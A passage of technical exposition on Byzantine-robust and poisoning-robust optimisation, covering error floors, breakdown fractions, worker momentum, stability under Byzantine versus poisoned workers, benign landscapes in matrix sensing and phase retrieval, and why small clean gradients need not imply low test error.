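If the (w + c) group is Byzantine, the clean gradient is (w − c)/3 and the minimum is at c. If the (w − c) group is Byzantine, the minimum is at −c. In both cases the honest workers satisfy the heterogeneity condition with G = 0 and B² = 2. The algorithm's output w is the same in both cases, so in one of them the clean gradient at w has magnitude at least c/3. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no algorithm can guarantee any bound on the clean gradient.

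With a general Byzantine share α, the same construction works if B² ≥ (1 − 2α)/α, which means

α ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

This breakdown fraction is one half for B = 0, one third for B = 1, one quarter for B² = 2 and one eleventh for B = 3. Gaucher and colleagues restate a theorem by Allouah and colleagues that gives the floor below this fraction. For any distributed algorithm, there are honest losses for which the output satisfies

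‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ (G²/4) · α/(1 − (2 + B²)α),

and a similar bound, with G²/(8ξ) in place of G²/4, holds for the loss gap. The hard cases are quadratic, and their clean objective is ξ-strongly convex. With G = B = 1, the clean gradient has length at least 0.35 when 20% of workers are Byzantine and at least 0.87 when 30% are.

An aggregator with the smallest possible κ, α/(1 − 2α), would come close to this limit. The upper bound then gives a floor of G²α/(1 − (2 + B²)α), which is four times the lower bound, so the corresponding gradient norms differ by a factor of two. Known rules tolerate fewer Byzantine workers. With κ = 2f/(m − 3f), the condition κB² < 1 becomes α < 1/(3 + 2B²). When B² = 2, this requires α to be below one seventh instead of one quarter.

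The tolerated share can be tiny if the honest losses have very different shapes. Gaucher and colleagues note that B² can be as large as 2(β/ξ − 1) for smooth, strongly convex problems, where β/ξ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. If this ratio is 100, the worst-case breakdown fraction is 0.5%.

### Why the server needs a memory

The guarantee so far assumes exact local gradients, but small random batches add noise with mean zero and total variance at most s². With an ordinary average, this noise shrinks as more workers take part and cancels out over many rounds. With a robust aggregator, it gives the adversary more room to hide. Ruan and colleagues find that the squared error floor becomes of order

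κ(G² + s²)/(1 − κB²),

so the floor is positive even if all honest workers have the same data.

The two-world example from the previous section explains why, with messages in place of examples. In world A, all honest messages are 0. In world B, each is s/√α with probability α and 0 otherwise. The adversary can again hide the difference by sending large values in world A and zeros in world B. If the server ignores which worker sent each message, it learns no more about which world it is in from a thousand rounds than from one. According to Ruan and colleagues, Karimireddy and colleagues proved in 2021 that every such method has a squared error of order αs². In the two-world example, the loss is strongly convex, and the attack affects both the gradient and the loss gap.

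A server can use the workers' labels to tell the two worlds apart. In world A, the same minority of workers always sends the large values. In world B, different honest workers take turns sending them, and each honest worker's average over many rounds approaches s√α. A server that tracks each worker across rounds can therefore take the average on which the majority agrees.

Worker momentum is a simple way to do this. Each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients,

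v_i ← θv_i + (1 − θ)g_i,

and the server aggregates these averages. If w stayed fixed, the variance of v_i would fall to s²(1 − θ)/(1 + θ), or about 5% of s² for θ = 0.9 and 0.5% for θ = 0.99. The drawback is that v_i contains gradients from earlier values of w. Ruan and colleagues balance the two effects by making 1 − θ proportional to the step size and shrinking both as 1/√T. The average squared gradient is then at most of order

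(F(w_0) − F* + (1 + κ)s²)/((1 − κB²)√T) + κG²/(1 − κB²),

and the noise no longer contributes to the floor.

The formal theorem requires κB² < 1/56. Even with the smallest possible κ, this limits the Byzantine share to about 1.7% when B = 1, although the breakdown fraction is one third. Different parameters relax the condition to κB² < 1/28, which still allows only about 3.3%. Ruan and colleagues also prove, again using a strongly convex quadratic and an adversarial aggregator, that the method without momentum has an unavoidable noise floor in both the squared gradient and the loss gap. The example confirms a floor of order κs², but this floor stays bounded as κB² approaches 1.

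Their experiments, which trained a small network on handwritten digits with 17 workers and no attackers, fit this account. When the workers had similar data and used batches of a single example, robust aggregation without momentum did much worse than ordinary averaging, and momentum removed most of the difference. When the workers had very different data and used batches of 64, robust aggregation did worse than averaging with or without momentum, which made almost no difference.

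*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents SafeguardSGD, which permanently excludes workers based on their past gradients. The server adds up each worker's gradients over a short and a long window. In each window, it chooses as a reference a worker whose sum is close to those of more than half of all workers, and it removes any worker whose sum is too far from the reference's. It then averages the remaining workers' gradients and adds a little random noise to help the parameters leave saddle points.

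The sums expose a steady bias because it grows faster than independent noise. Suppose each honest gradient lies within distance 1 of the true gradient. Over 10,000 rounds, independent errors add up to a length of about 100, while a bias of 0.1 in a constant direction adds up to 1,000. To stay in the pool, a Byzantine worker must therefore keep its bias to about 0.01 per round on average, up to constants and logarithms. Summing over more rounds lowers this limit further, so the error has no fixed floor.

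For any α below ½, at least a constant fraction of the iterates satisfy ‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ τ and have no Hessian eigenvalue below −√τ after about

(α² + 1/m) · d(F(w_0) − F*)/τ⁴

rounds, with the smoothness and noise constants set to 1 and logarithms left out. The factor d disappears if a small gradient is enough. With 100 workers, making 10% of them Byzantine doubles the number of rounds, and making 40% Byzantine multiplies it by 17. Allen-Zhu and colleagues calculate that ByzantinePGD with filtering would need about αd²/τ⁵ + d³/(τ⁵m) gradients per worker for the same curvature tolerance, and that it requires α < ¼.

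This result is consistent with the statistical lower bound because workers draw fresh examples in every round, so the number n in the bound keeps growing. The theorem assumes that all honest workers share one objective, so it does not apply to workers with different data distributions. In that setting, an honest worker with unusual data would send gradients that consistently differ from the others, and these could be indistinguishable from an attacker's.

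### Fixed-length steps and Muon

Some recent methods keep the momentum but change how the server uses it. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness*, study losses whose curvature can grow with the gradient:

‖∇F_i(w) − ∇F_i(w′)‖ ≤ (L₀ + L₁ · sup‖∇F_i(u)‖) · ‖w − w′‖,

where u ranges over the line segment from w to w′. The function w⁴ is an example. Its second derivative 12w² has no upper bound, so it is not β-smooth for any β, but it satisfies this condition with L₀ = 12 and L₁ = 3. An ordinary gradient step can overshoot badly on such a function. The server therefore divides the aggregated momentum by its length and takes a step of fixed size. After K rounds, the smallest expected gradient norm is at most

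O(K^(−1/4)) + 4κ₁ζ,

where ζ plays the role of G with B = 0.

The coefficient κ₁ comes from a robustness condition without squares, which compares the aggregation error with the average distance of the honest messages from their mean. This makes the bound much weaker for small Byzantine shares. In the example with f ones and m − f zeros, the unsquared condition requires

κ₁ ≥ (m − f)/(2(m − 2f)),

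which exceeds ½ even if there is only one Byzantine worker. The floor is therefore always above 2ζ. For β-smooth losses, the squared condition gives a floor of about 0.14G with 1% Byzantine workers and the rule of Gaucher and colleagues. Bolatov and colleagues call their floor irreducible, but the known lower bounds establish only that some floor must remain when honest workers disagree, and those bounds shrink with α.

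Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, extend the idea to Muon, a recent optimiser for neural networks. Muon treats the momentum of each weight matrix as a matrix and sets all of its nonzero singular values to 1, so that weak directions receive steps as large as strong ones. The matching measure of the gradient is the nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. If the honest workers' average disagreement in this norm is at most ζ plus B times the norm of the clean gradient, the floor for nonconvex losses is

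4qζ/(1 − 4qB),

where q is the aggregator's coefficient in an unsquared condition similar to that of Bolatov and colleagues. The theorem requires 4qB < 1. Malinovsky and colleagues note that q is at least ½ in the worst case. The theorem then applies only if B < ½, and its floor is at least 2ζ/(1 − 2B). They tune the step size to obtain a rate of K^(−1/4) only for the case without Byzantine workers.

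In experiments on CIFAR-10, 25 workers with very different data trained an 11-million-parameter image classifier, and five of the workers were Byzantine. Under an adaptive attack, Muon reached 74.0% accuracy, and the next best method, which uses only the signs of the momentum, reached 41.3%. Most of this lead does not come from robustness, since Muon also led by about 88% to 54% without an attack. When Muon and a simpler normalised method continued from the same trained network, a sign-flipping attack reduced Muon's accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points less than the other method's (95% interval 0.6 to 3.3).

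A separate test isolated the effect of the aggregator. The attacker queried the robust aggregation rule, then chose among four forged messages. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with a plain mean and from 88.1% to 36.5% with a version of the geometric median. Robust aggregation clearly helped, but the model trained with it still lost more than half its accuracy.

### Whether Byzantine workers do more harm than poisoned data

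The bounds on the clean gradient are similar for Byzantine workers and workers with poisoned data. In the breakdown example, the hostile workers only had to act like honest workers whose data favoured a different answer, which workers with poisoned data can also do. Boudou and colleagues point out that the best upper bound against Byzantine workers has the same order as the lower bound for poisoned data. Knowing that the corrupted messages are real gradients can therefore improve the best achievable bound by only a constant factor.

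Earlier work went further and argued that the two threats are equivalent. According to Boudou and colleagues, Farhadkhani and colleagues claimed such an equivalence in 2022 for learning problems with enough data to recover the right model, but they analysed ordinary averaging without a robust aggregator. In 2024, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that the two threats also led to comparable losses on new data under robust training, but the honest workers drew fresh examples in every round, so there was no fixed training set to overfit.

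Boudou and colleagues study the more common case in which each honest worker reuses a fixed set of n examples. They ask how much replacing one of those examples can change the trained model. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one example changes the expected loss on any test example by at most ε. The expected gap between the loss on the honest workers' training examples and the loss on new examples is then also at most ε.

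They consider convex losses with gradients no longer than C, and an aggregator that averages the m − f gradients whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. After T steps of size η, the stability bound for f poisoned workers is

2ηC²T · (f/(m − f) + 1/((m − f)n)),

and they prove that its order is optimal. One changed example can make the aggregator exchange at most f of the m − f workers it averages. Since every gradient involved has length at most C, the average can change only by order Cf/(m − f).

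Byzantine workers can exploit the change much more effectively. For f ≥ m/3, Boudou and colleagues prove that the term f/(m − f) grows to at least order √(f/(m − 2f)). Their proof uses a linear loss with one parameter. With 15 workers, five of them Byzantine, it works as follows:

- Five honest workers always send the gradient C and the other five send −C.
- The Byzantine workers send 2C. Together with the honest workers at C they form the most tightly clustered group of ten, so the aggregator returns 1.5C in every step.
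- If one example on a worker at C changes, the Byzantine workers notice the slightly different gradient and send a huge number instead. The aggregator discards them and returns almost 0.

Changing one example thus moves the final parameter from −1.5ηCT to nearly 0. Workers with poisoned data cannot reproduce this attack, because their gradients cannot exceed C and their datasets cannot depend on what the honest workers send.

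In a constructed family of problems with one example per worker, the generalisation gap is exactly 1/(4(m − f)) times the instability. The gap under the Byzantine attack is then larger than the gap under any poisoning attack by a factor of order (m − f)/√(f(m − 2f)). This expression equals 2 when a third of the workers are Byzantine and about 3 when seven of 15 are.

The evidence is weaker when a smaller share of workers is corrupted. With one corrupted worker in 100, the upper bounds differ about tenfold, with a term of at least 0.10 for Byzantine workers and 0.01 for poisoned ones. But there is no matching lower bound for shares below one third, so part of that difference may come from the proof. In simulations with 15 workers and the same kind of worst-case data as the proofs, the Byzantine attack did more harm than the worst poisoning attack for every f from 1 to 7. Boudou and colleagues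 also give results for smooth nonconvex losses, which they take as a sign that the difference does not depend on convexity.

If the difference matters in practice, zero-knowledge proofs can reduce it. A worker can use one to prove that its message is the correct gradient for a dataset it committed to before training, without revealing the data. Boudou and colleagues note that such proofs would prevent Byzantine behaviour but not poisoning, so the server would still need a robust aggregator.

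## Problems where the promise does reach the global optimum

A small clean gradient can occur near a local maximum, and even a second-order stationary point can be a local minimum with a high loss. Some clean objectives F exclude these cases. If F satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, a small gradient implies a loss close to the minimum. If F has a benign landscape, every second-order stationary point is a global minimum.

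### When a small gradient implies a low loss

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds on a region with constant μ > 0 if every w in the region satisfies

‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(w) − F*),

where F* is the minimum of F. The excess loss F(w) − F* is then at most ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2μ). A robust method that reaches a clean gradient of Cσ√ε therefore has an excess loss of at most C²σ²ε/(2μ). This bound is proportional to ε, so cutting the corruption a hundredfold also cuts the bound a hundredfold.

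The inequality also speeds up descent. Substituting it into the earlier bound for a step with a Δ-inexact gradient gives

F(w⁺) − F* ≤ (1 − μ/β)(F(w) − F*) + Δ²/(2β).

The excess loss shrinks geometrically until it is close to Δ²/(2μ). Strongly convex functions satisfy the inequality, and so do some nonconvex functions with many minima.

The two-weight network that predicts uvx is an example. Its excess loss is ½(uv − 1)² and its squared gradient norm is (uv − 1)²(u² + v²), so the inequality holds with equality at each point for μ = u² + v². No positive μ works at the saddle u = v = 0, but a single positive μ works on any region that excludes a neighborhood of the saddle, even though the minima form a curve, uv = 1.

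This network also caused trouble earlier, because a bound on the gradient spread over a large region made the error floor too high to exclude the bad weights u = v = 5. The robust mean estimator that Li and colleagues use does not need σ in advance, and its error scales with the spread at the current weights. Suppose it returns zero at some (u, v) other than the saddle. The clean gradient there is at most C√ε times the local spread, which was √(u² + v²) · √(2(uv − 1)² + 1). The factor u² + v² cancels, and the excess loss is at most

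C²ε/(2 − 4C²ε).

With C = 1 and 1% corruption, this is about 0.005. At u = v = 5, the clean gradient has length 170 and the estimator's error is at most 24, so descent cannot stop there.

### Wide neural networks

For a network with squared error on n training examples, the inequality follows from a short calculation. Let r be the vector of the n prediction errors and J the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's output on each example. The training loss is L = ‖r‖²/(2n), its gradient is Jᵀr/n, and

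‖∇L‖² = rᵀJJᵀr/n² ≥ 2 · (λ_min(JJᵀ)/n) · L.

So the inequality holds with μ = λ_min(JJᵀ)/n if this is positive, which requires at least as many parameters as examples. The n × n matrix JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel. In a sufficiently wide network, it changes little while the weights stay near their random starting values. In 2020, Chaoyue Liu, Libin Zhu and Mikhail Belkin used this to prove that such networks satisfy the inequality throughout a ball around the starting point.

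The result concerns the training objective, whatever the labels are. It explains why ordinary gradient descent on a poisoned sample can drive the loss to zero on planted examples as well as clean ones.

A robust method needs the inequality to hold for the clean-sample objective or for F. It holds for the clean-sample objective near the starting point, but μ is tiny. If the rows of J have an average squared length of b, the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ is at most b, so μ is at most b/n. With b = 1, n = 60,000, σ = 0.1, C = 1 and 1% corruption, the bound on the excess loss is at least 3. A network that outputs zero for every input has a loss of only ½ when the labels are ±1.

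A better proof could not remove this problem entirely. Suppose the rows of J are orthogonal, so that changing the prediction on one example does not affect the predictions on the others. If the adversary replaces an example, the remaining data contain no information about its original label, so no method can fit it.

The situation is similar for F. Near its starting point, a wide network behaves like a linear model in its weights, and μ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the average outer product of the output gradient with itself. These eigenvalues add up to b. If there are a million nonzero eigenvalues and b = 1, the smallest is at most one millionth, and the bound in the same example rises to at least 50. The inequality is a good explanation of why wide networks fit their training data, but it does not turn a robust gradient guarantee into a useful bound on clean loss.

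### Benign landscapes with tolerances

Li and colleagues list several problems in which every second-order stationary point of the usual nonconvex objective is a global minimum. They include matrix sensing, matrix completion (filling in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix), phase retrieval (recovering a signal from measurements without signs), dictionary learning and tensor decomposition. These results require assumptions about the data, such as Gaussian measurements or randomly chosen entries.

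Exact benignness is not quite enough, because robust methods only reach approximate stationary points. The quantitative version is the strict saddle property. A function has it with constants (ε_g, ε_H, ζ) if every point satisfies at least one of the following:

- the gradient is longer than ε_g;
- the Hessian has an eigenvalue below −ε_H;
- the point lies within distance ζ of a local minimum.

An (ε_g, ε_H)-second-order stationary point fails the first two conditions, so it must be within ζ of a local minimum. If all local minima are global, the method has found an approximate solution. This argument applies only if the error floor is low enough to meet the required tolerances.

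### Robust matrix sensing

Li and colleagues work out one case in full, matrix sensing. The unknown d × d matrix M* has rank r and can be written as U*U*ᵀ. A clean measurement y_i is ⟨A_i, M*⟩, the sum of the entrywise products of a Gaussian matrix A_i and M*, possibly plus noise with standard deviation s. As in their lower bound, the adversary can change both A_i and y_i in an ε fraction of the examples.

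The algorithm trains a d × r matrix U on half the squared error, with UUᵀ as its estimate. Because the entries of A_i are independent with variance 1, averaging over clean examples gives, apart from a constant due to noise,

F(U) = ½‖UUᵀ − M*‖²,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The minima are U* and its rotations U*R, all of which give the same matrix M*. For d = r = 1 and M* = 1, this is the earlier one-parameter example ½(w² − 1)².

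Let λ₁ and λ_r be the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of M*. F has the strict saddle property with

ε_g = λ_r^(3/2)/24, ε_H = λ_r/3 and ζ = √λ_r/3.

The algorithm can start at any U whose largest singular value is at most √Γ, where Γ is a known number at least 36 times λ₁. It then uses robust estimates of the gradient and Hessian, as in the general second-order method, until it is within ζ of a solution.

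The general theorem requires every iterate to stay in the region, and Li and colleagues can prove that they do for this problem. When U is large, the gradient points outward strongly enough that a descent step shrinks U despite the estimation error. The algorithm takes a curvature step only when the estimated gradient is small, which implies that the largest singular value of U is at most √Γ/2. A curvature step has length at most √Γ/36, so it cannot leave the region either.

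Within distance ζ of a solution, F satisfies a local regularity condition. If P is the solution nearest to U, then

⟨∇F(U), U − P⟩ ≥ (λ_r/3)‖U − P‖² + ‖∇F(U)‖²/(20λ₁).

Moving against the gradient therefore brings U closer to P. The condition is weaker than strong convexity, since it only compares U with the nearest solution. It also implies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality in this neighbourhood, because the gradient norm is at least λ_r/3 times the distance to P and smoothness bounds the excess loss by a constant times the squared distance. Matrix sensing thus needs curvature information only to reach the neighbourhood, where the gradient is enough.

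### Why exact recovery is possible

If the measurements have no noise, the algorithm can recover M* to any accuracy although the adversary still controls a fixed fraction of the data. This may seem to contradict the error floor of order σ√ε, but here σ depends on U and vanishes at the solution. The gradient on a clean example is

⟨A_i, UUᵀ − M*⟩(A_i + A_iᵀ)U.

At the solution, the first factor is zero for every clean example. Away from the solution, Li and colleagues bound the spread of the clean gradients by √8 · ‖UUᵀ − M*‖ times the largest singular value of U. As U approaches a solution, the clean gradients vary less, which makes it harder for an adversary to disguise corrupted gradients as normal variation.

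With d = r = 1 and M* = 1, the gradient on a clean example is 2u(u² − 1)a², where a is a standard Gaussian number. Its mean is 2u(u² − 1), and its standard deviation is √2 times the size of that mean. At 1% corruption with C = 1, the estimator's error is therefore at most about 14% of the mean clean gradient, for every u. An error this small never changes the direction of a step, so descent from any u other than 0 can reach a solution. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of order σ√ε, which came from a problem where clean gradients differ even at the best parameters, because here they are all zero at u = ±1.

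In higher dimensions, one step of size 1/Γ multiplies the squared distance to the nearest solution by at most

1 − 2/(3κ) + 8C√ε + 32C²ε,

where κ = Γ/λ_r and C is a constant of the estimator. If ε is small enough, this is below 1, and the error and the distance shrink together. Without corruption and with κ = 36, the algorithm needs about 740 steps to reduce the distance a thousandfold.

Measurement noise restores the floor. The spread then stays of order s near the solution, however accurate U is. In Theorem 1.7, Li and colleagues assume that ε is at most of order 1/(κ³r³) and that the sample size is of order d²r²/ε, up to logarithms and a smaller term. With high probability their algorithm returns a matrix of rank r whose distance from M* is

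- arbitrarily small if s = 0;
- of order κs√ε if 0 < s < rΓ;
- of order s√ε if s ≥ rΓ.

When the noise is this large, the method skips the nonconvex optimisation and robustly estimates the mean of y_iA_i, which equals M* for clean data.

The tolerated corruption is very small. Because Γ is at least 36λ₁, κ cannot be below 36. At r = 1 and κ = 36, the most favourable case,

1/(κ³r³) = 1/46,656 ≈ 0.002%.

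For a 100 × 100 matrix, this corruption level requires about 470 million examples, of which the adversary may change about 10,000. With rank 5 and λ₁ = 10λ_r, the fraction it may change drops to about one in six billion. These figures leave out the theorem's constants. With the values that Li and colleagues substitute into the proof, the gradient condition limits the fraction to c²/(65,536r²κ³), where c is an unspecified constant. At r = 1 and κ = 36, this limit is about c² divided by three billion.

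Much of this weakness may come from the proof, which for the first phase of the algorithm uses the largest spread over the whole region. The second phase uses the spread at the current iterate and requires only that ε be below about 1/(144C²κ²), or one in 190,000 for C = 1. A finer analysis of the first phase might therefore show that the algorithm tolerates more corruption. The theorem shows that exact recovery from partly corrupted data is possible in principle, but only at corruption levels so low that few applications could guarantee them.

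### Truthful data that create bad minima

The landscape of matrix sensing is benign for a particular distribution of clean data. If the clean data follow a different distribution, F itself may have bad local minima, and estimating its derivatives accurately does not help. *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing* (2026) describes the requirements on the amount and geometric uniformity of the data as "quite stringent".

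Cheng and Ge (2018), in *Non-Convex Matrix Completion Against a Semi-Random Adversary*, showed how easily an adversary can violate these assumptions without adding false data. The standard model reveals each entry of M* independently with probability p. Their semi-random adversary then looks at M* and the revealed entries, and may reveal the true values of any other entries it chooses.

In their example, every entry of M* is 1, so the right answer is uuᵀ with u = (1, …, 1). Split the rows and columns into two equal groups. The adversary reveals entries within a group γ times as often as entries between groups. One can think of two communities of users who mostly rate their own community's films. Now consider a u that equals β on one group and −β on the other. The squared-error objective has zero gradient there if

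γ(β² − 1) + (β² + 1) = 0, or γ = (1 + β²)/(1 − β²).

Cheng and Ge show that all eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive for β between about 0.84 and 0.9, so this u is a local minimum. With β = 0.9 and γ ≈ 9.5, this u gives 0.81 within groups and −0.81 between them, where the correct value is 1 everywhere. The Frobenius norm of the error matrix is 29% larger than that of M*, so predicting zero everywhere would give a smaller error. The many entries within groups keep each group's values near ±0.9, and the fewer entries between groups are too weak to flip one group's sign.

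A careful starting point does not reliably solve the problem. Many methods start from the leading singular vectors of the observed matrix, but Cheng and Ge give a rank-2 example in which extra entries replace one of the two correct directions with a perpendicular one. The convex alternative minimises the sum of singular values subject to matching the observed entries. Extra entries do not affect it, because they only add constraints that M* already satisfies. However, this method can require a lot of computation for large matrices.

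The repair keeps the nonconvex objective and reweights the observed entries before training. It treats rows and columns as the vertices of a graph and each observed entry as an edge, then looks for weights that make the graph spectrally similar to one containing every entry. Two graphs are spectrally similar if, for any numbers assigned to the vertices, the weighted sum of squared differences across the edges is nearly the same in both, after scaling. Such weights exist because giving the adversary's edges zero weight leaves a random graph. An algorithm finds suitable weights in nearly linear time without knowing which edges the adversary added. Checking the number of entries in each row and column would not be enough, because the counterexamples have equal counts everywhere.

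With these weights, every local minimum has a relative squared error of at most a chosen η. The required p grows as 1/η² and with the sixth powers of the rank and the condition number of M*. Cheng and Ge leave exact recovery as an open question. Their weights depend only on the positions of the entries, so they don't protect against false values.

### The same problem in matrix sensing

Gao and Cheng (2023), in *Robust Matrix Sensing in the Semi-Random Model*, study an adversary who may add any number of sensing matrices, again with correct measurements. The matrix completion example also works here. Given n Gaussian measurements of the all-ones matrix, the adversary adds, for each entry within a group, a sensing matrix whose only nonzero value is √((γ − 1)n) at that entry. The total squared error then gives entries within groups γ times the weight of entries between groups, which creates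 the same bad minimum. For a 100 × 100 matrix, 5,000 extra measurements are enough for any n.

If the additions are a small enough fraction of the data, a method for strong contamination can treat them as outliers. But the adversary can split each large matrix into many copies with smaller entries, until the additions outnumber the original measurements. This violates any assumption that at most an ε fraction of the data is bad, with ε < ½. Strong contamination allows false measurements but limits how much of the data the adversary controls, whereas the semi-random model allows unlimited additions but requires them to be true.

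Reweighting in advance is harder here than in matrix completion. A standard sufficient condition for recovery is the restricted isometry property, under which the measurements approximately preserve the length of every low-rank matrix. Kelner, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Random Sparse Recovery in Nearly-Linear Time*, study the analogous problem for vectors with few nonzero entries and note that verifying the corresponding property is NP-hard, so it is difficult to learn good weights first. Their method instead adapts its steps to the current estimate. Gao and Cheng extend this approach to low-rank matrices. In each iteration, their algorithm computes new weights from the current solution and takes a weighted gradient step that is guaranteed to make local progress. Because the weights are recomputed each time, they only have to work for the current step rather than for every low-rank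 matrix at once.

### Changing the loss

Another approach is to leave the data alone and replace squared error with absolute error. The slope of ½e² grows with the error e, so outliers with large errors have a large influence, whereas the slope of |e| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the kink at zero.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018) analyse this loss in *Graphical Convergence of Subgradients in Nonconvex Optimization and Learning* for responses of the form φ(x̄·z), where z is the input, x̄ is the unknown parameter vector and φ is an increasing function. This describes a single artificial neuron with activation φ. Each response is an outlier with probability p, independently of the input, and clean responses have no noise. The size of an outlier may depend on the input, so the adversary can make all outlying responses agree with a different vector x₀.

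Suppose we scale the responses so that the slope of φ lies between q and 1. For Gaussian inputs, any slope vector v of the average absolute error at a point x satisfies

v·(x − x̄) ≥ (q√(2/π) − 2p)‖x − x̄‖.

The first term is the pull of clean examples towards x̄. An outlier can at worst replace a pull towards x̄ with an equally strong pull away from it, which gives the factor 2. If p is below q/√(2π), or about 0.40q, the bracket is positive and x̄ is the only stationary point. The outlier term uses a slightly loose bound on the average of |z·(x − x̄)|. Using the exact average in both terms raises the threshold to q/2, which is 50% for linear regression.

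The main theorem of Davis and Drusvyatskiy extends this to a finite sample and a ball around the origin that contains x̄. With enough Gaussian examples, every stationary point lies within a distance of order √(d/n) of x̄, up to a factor that depends on the confidence level. The error therefore shrinks to zero as n grows, even at a constant outlier rate. The sample size in the theorem includes a factor of 2²¹, about two million, so the theorem is useful for showing how the error scales rather than for choosing a sample size.

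This guarantee holds only if the adversary leaves the inputs unchanged. In regression with one parameter, minimising the absolute error returns a weighted median of the ratios of response to input, with weights equal to the size of the inputs. A single planted example with an input of 10,000 outweighs a thousand clean ones with inputs around 1, so the adversary can set the estimate by choosing that example's response. The guarantee also depends on the outliers being placed at random, whereas a strong adversary would corrupt the examples whose loss most affects the solution.

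### Single neurons under strong contamination

A robust gradient estimator can cover corrupted inputs for the same neuron, using ordinary squared error. For inputs with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, the clean objective satisfies

∇F(x)·(x − x̄) ≥ q²‖x − x̄‖²,

because φ is increasing and its slope is at least q. This excludes bad stationary points. The excess loss is at most ½‖x − x̄‖², so the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds with μ = q⁴. Unlike the result for wide networks, this one concerns F and holds wherever the slope bounds do.

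If the inputs are Gaussian and the responses have no noise, the gradient spread is at most √3‖x − x̄‖. It shrinks with the distance to the solution, as in matrix sensing. Given enough data and small steps, descent with a robust estimator converges to x̄ as long as

C√(3ε) < q².

With C = 1, this allows about 2% corruption when q = 0.5 but only 0.003% when q = 0.1. Against the weaker adversary, absolute error tolerates 25% corruption when q = 0.5 and 5% when q = 0.1. Both arguments fail for the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for all negative inputs and therefore has q = 0. A proof for ReLU has to use the fact that some examples fall in the sloping part, because no positive lower bound on the slope holds for every example.

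### Phase retrieval

Phase retrieval is the problem of recovering a vector x from measurements y_i = (a_i·x)², which do not include the sign of a_i·x. It is a form of rank-one matrix sensing, because (a_i·x)² = ⟨a_ia_iᵀ, xxᵀ⟩. But the entries of each sensing matrix a_ia_iᵀ are not independent, so Theorem 1.7 does not apply.

For Gaussian a_i and ‖x‖ = 1, we can find all the stationary points directly. With squared error, the clean gradient at u is

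∇F(u) = (6‖u‖² − 2)u − 4(u·x)x.

The gradient is zero at the solutions x and −x, at the origin, and at every vector perpendicular to x with squared length 1/3. The origin is a local maximum. The perpendicular vectors are strict saddles because the second derivative along x is −4 there. The only local minima are therefore x and −x, and the general second-order method can exclude the other critical points if its tolerances are small enough.

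Near x, the problem again resembles matrix sensing. At a small distance h from the solution, the clean gradient pulls towards it with strength at least 4h, to leading order. Without measurement noise, the gradient spread is at most about 41h. With 0.5% corruption and C = 1, the estimator's error is at most 2.9h, which is too small to reverse the pull. Given enough data, robust gradient descent that starts close to x or −x can therefore recover it exactly, even if the adversary changes both the vectors a_i and the measurements.

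Even with absolute error, we still have to avoid bad stationary points here. Davis and Drusvyatskiy's theorem does not apply because it requires an increasing φ, and squaring is not increasing. The average absolute error has the same value at u and −u, so the origin is a stationary point even though it is not a solution.

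## Why a small clean gradient does not mean low test error

Apart from problems with favourable landscapes, the theory promises a small clean gradient and sometimes the absence of strong negative curvature. Someone who trains a classifier wants few mistakes on new data. Getting from one to the other takes two claims:

- If the clean gradient is small, the clean loss is low.
- If the clean loss is low, the model makes few mistakes on new clean examples.

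Both can fail for neural networks, even without an adversary.

### A network that has switched off

Take a network with one hidden layer. Hidden unit j applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and the network outputs

h(x) = b + Σ_j a_j max(0, u_j·x + c_j).

Suppose that every clean input has length at most 1, and that half the labels are 1 and half are −1. If each hidden bias c_j is below −‖u_j‖, then u_j·x + c_j is negative for every clean input. All hidden units output zero, and the network predicts b whatever the input. With half the squared error as the loss, the clean objective near these weights is

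F = ½(b² + 1),

which depends on no parameter except b. At b = 0 the gradient is exactly zero. The Hessian has one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest are 0, so the point is second-order stationary with both tolerances at zero. It is even a local minimum. Yet the network gives every input the same output and is wrong on half of them, whichever class we assign to that output. If the first coordinate of x is ½ for one class and −½ for the other, two working hidden units would bring the loss to zero.

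The theorems assume a smooth loss, and ReLU has a kink, but this hardly matters here because we can replace ReLU with the similar smooth function log(1 + e^z). When z is at most −10, this function's value and slope are both below 0.00005, so the gradient and any negative curvature are tiny instead of zero.

Better gradient estimates do not help, because the exact gradient is already zero. If a network is trained without a defence, a single planted example with a huge gradient could put it in this state by lowering every hidden bias in one step. The hidden units would then get no gradient from any clean example, so further descent on clean data could not reactivate them. A robust estimator prevents such a jump, but a dead network satisfies its guarantee as well as a good one does. Descent with exact gradients could not end at the dead network if it started from a loss below ½, but a randomly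 initialised network usually starts with a higher loss.

A network can be at a bad local minimum even when some examples still activate its hidden units. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues, 2017) studies two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights. It proves that for any finite training set that a linear classifier can separate, there is a local minimum with a loss above ½. At that minimum, at least half of the examples leave every hidden unit off, and the network classifies the others correctly by a wide enough margin that small changes to the weights don't affect their loss. The paper also gives an example in which stochastic gradient descent (SGD) very probably ends at a bad local minimum if the network is small, and at a global minimum if it is large enough.

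Bounded losses, which limit the influence of outliers, create another kind of flat region. Let m be the margin, y·h(x), which is positive when the prediction is right, and let the loss be 1/(1 + e^m). A model with m = −10 on every example is always confidently wrong, and its loss is close to its upper bound of 1. But the slope of the loss with respect to m is only about 0.00005 in magnitude, and the curvature is negative and about equally small.

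### Tolerances too loose to exclude anything

The size of the tolerance matters as much as its form. With a gradient spread of σ = 5, 5% corruption and a constant of 1, the error floor is

σ√ε = 5 × √0.05 ≈ 1.1.

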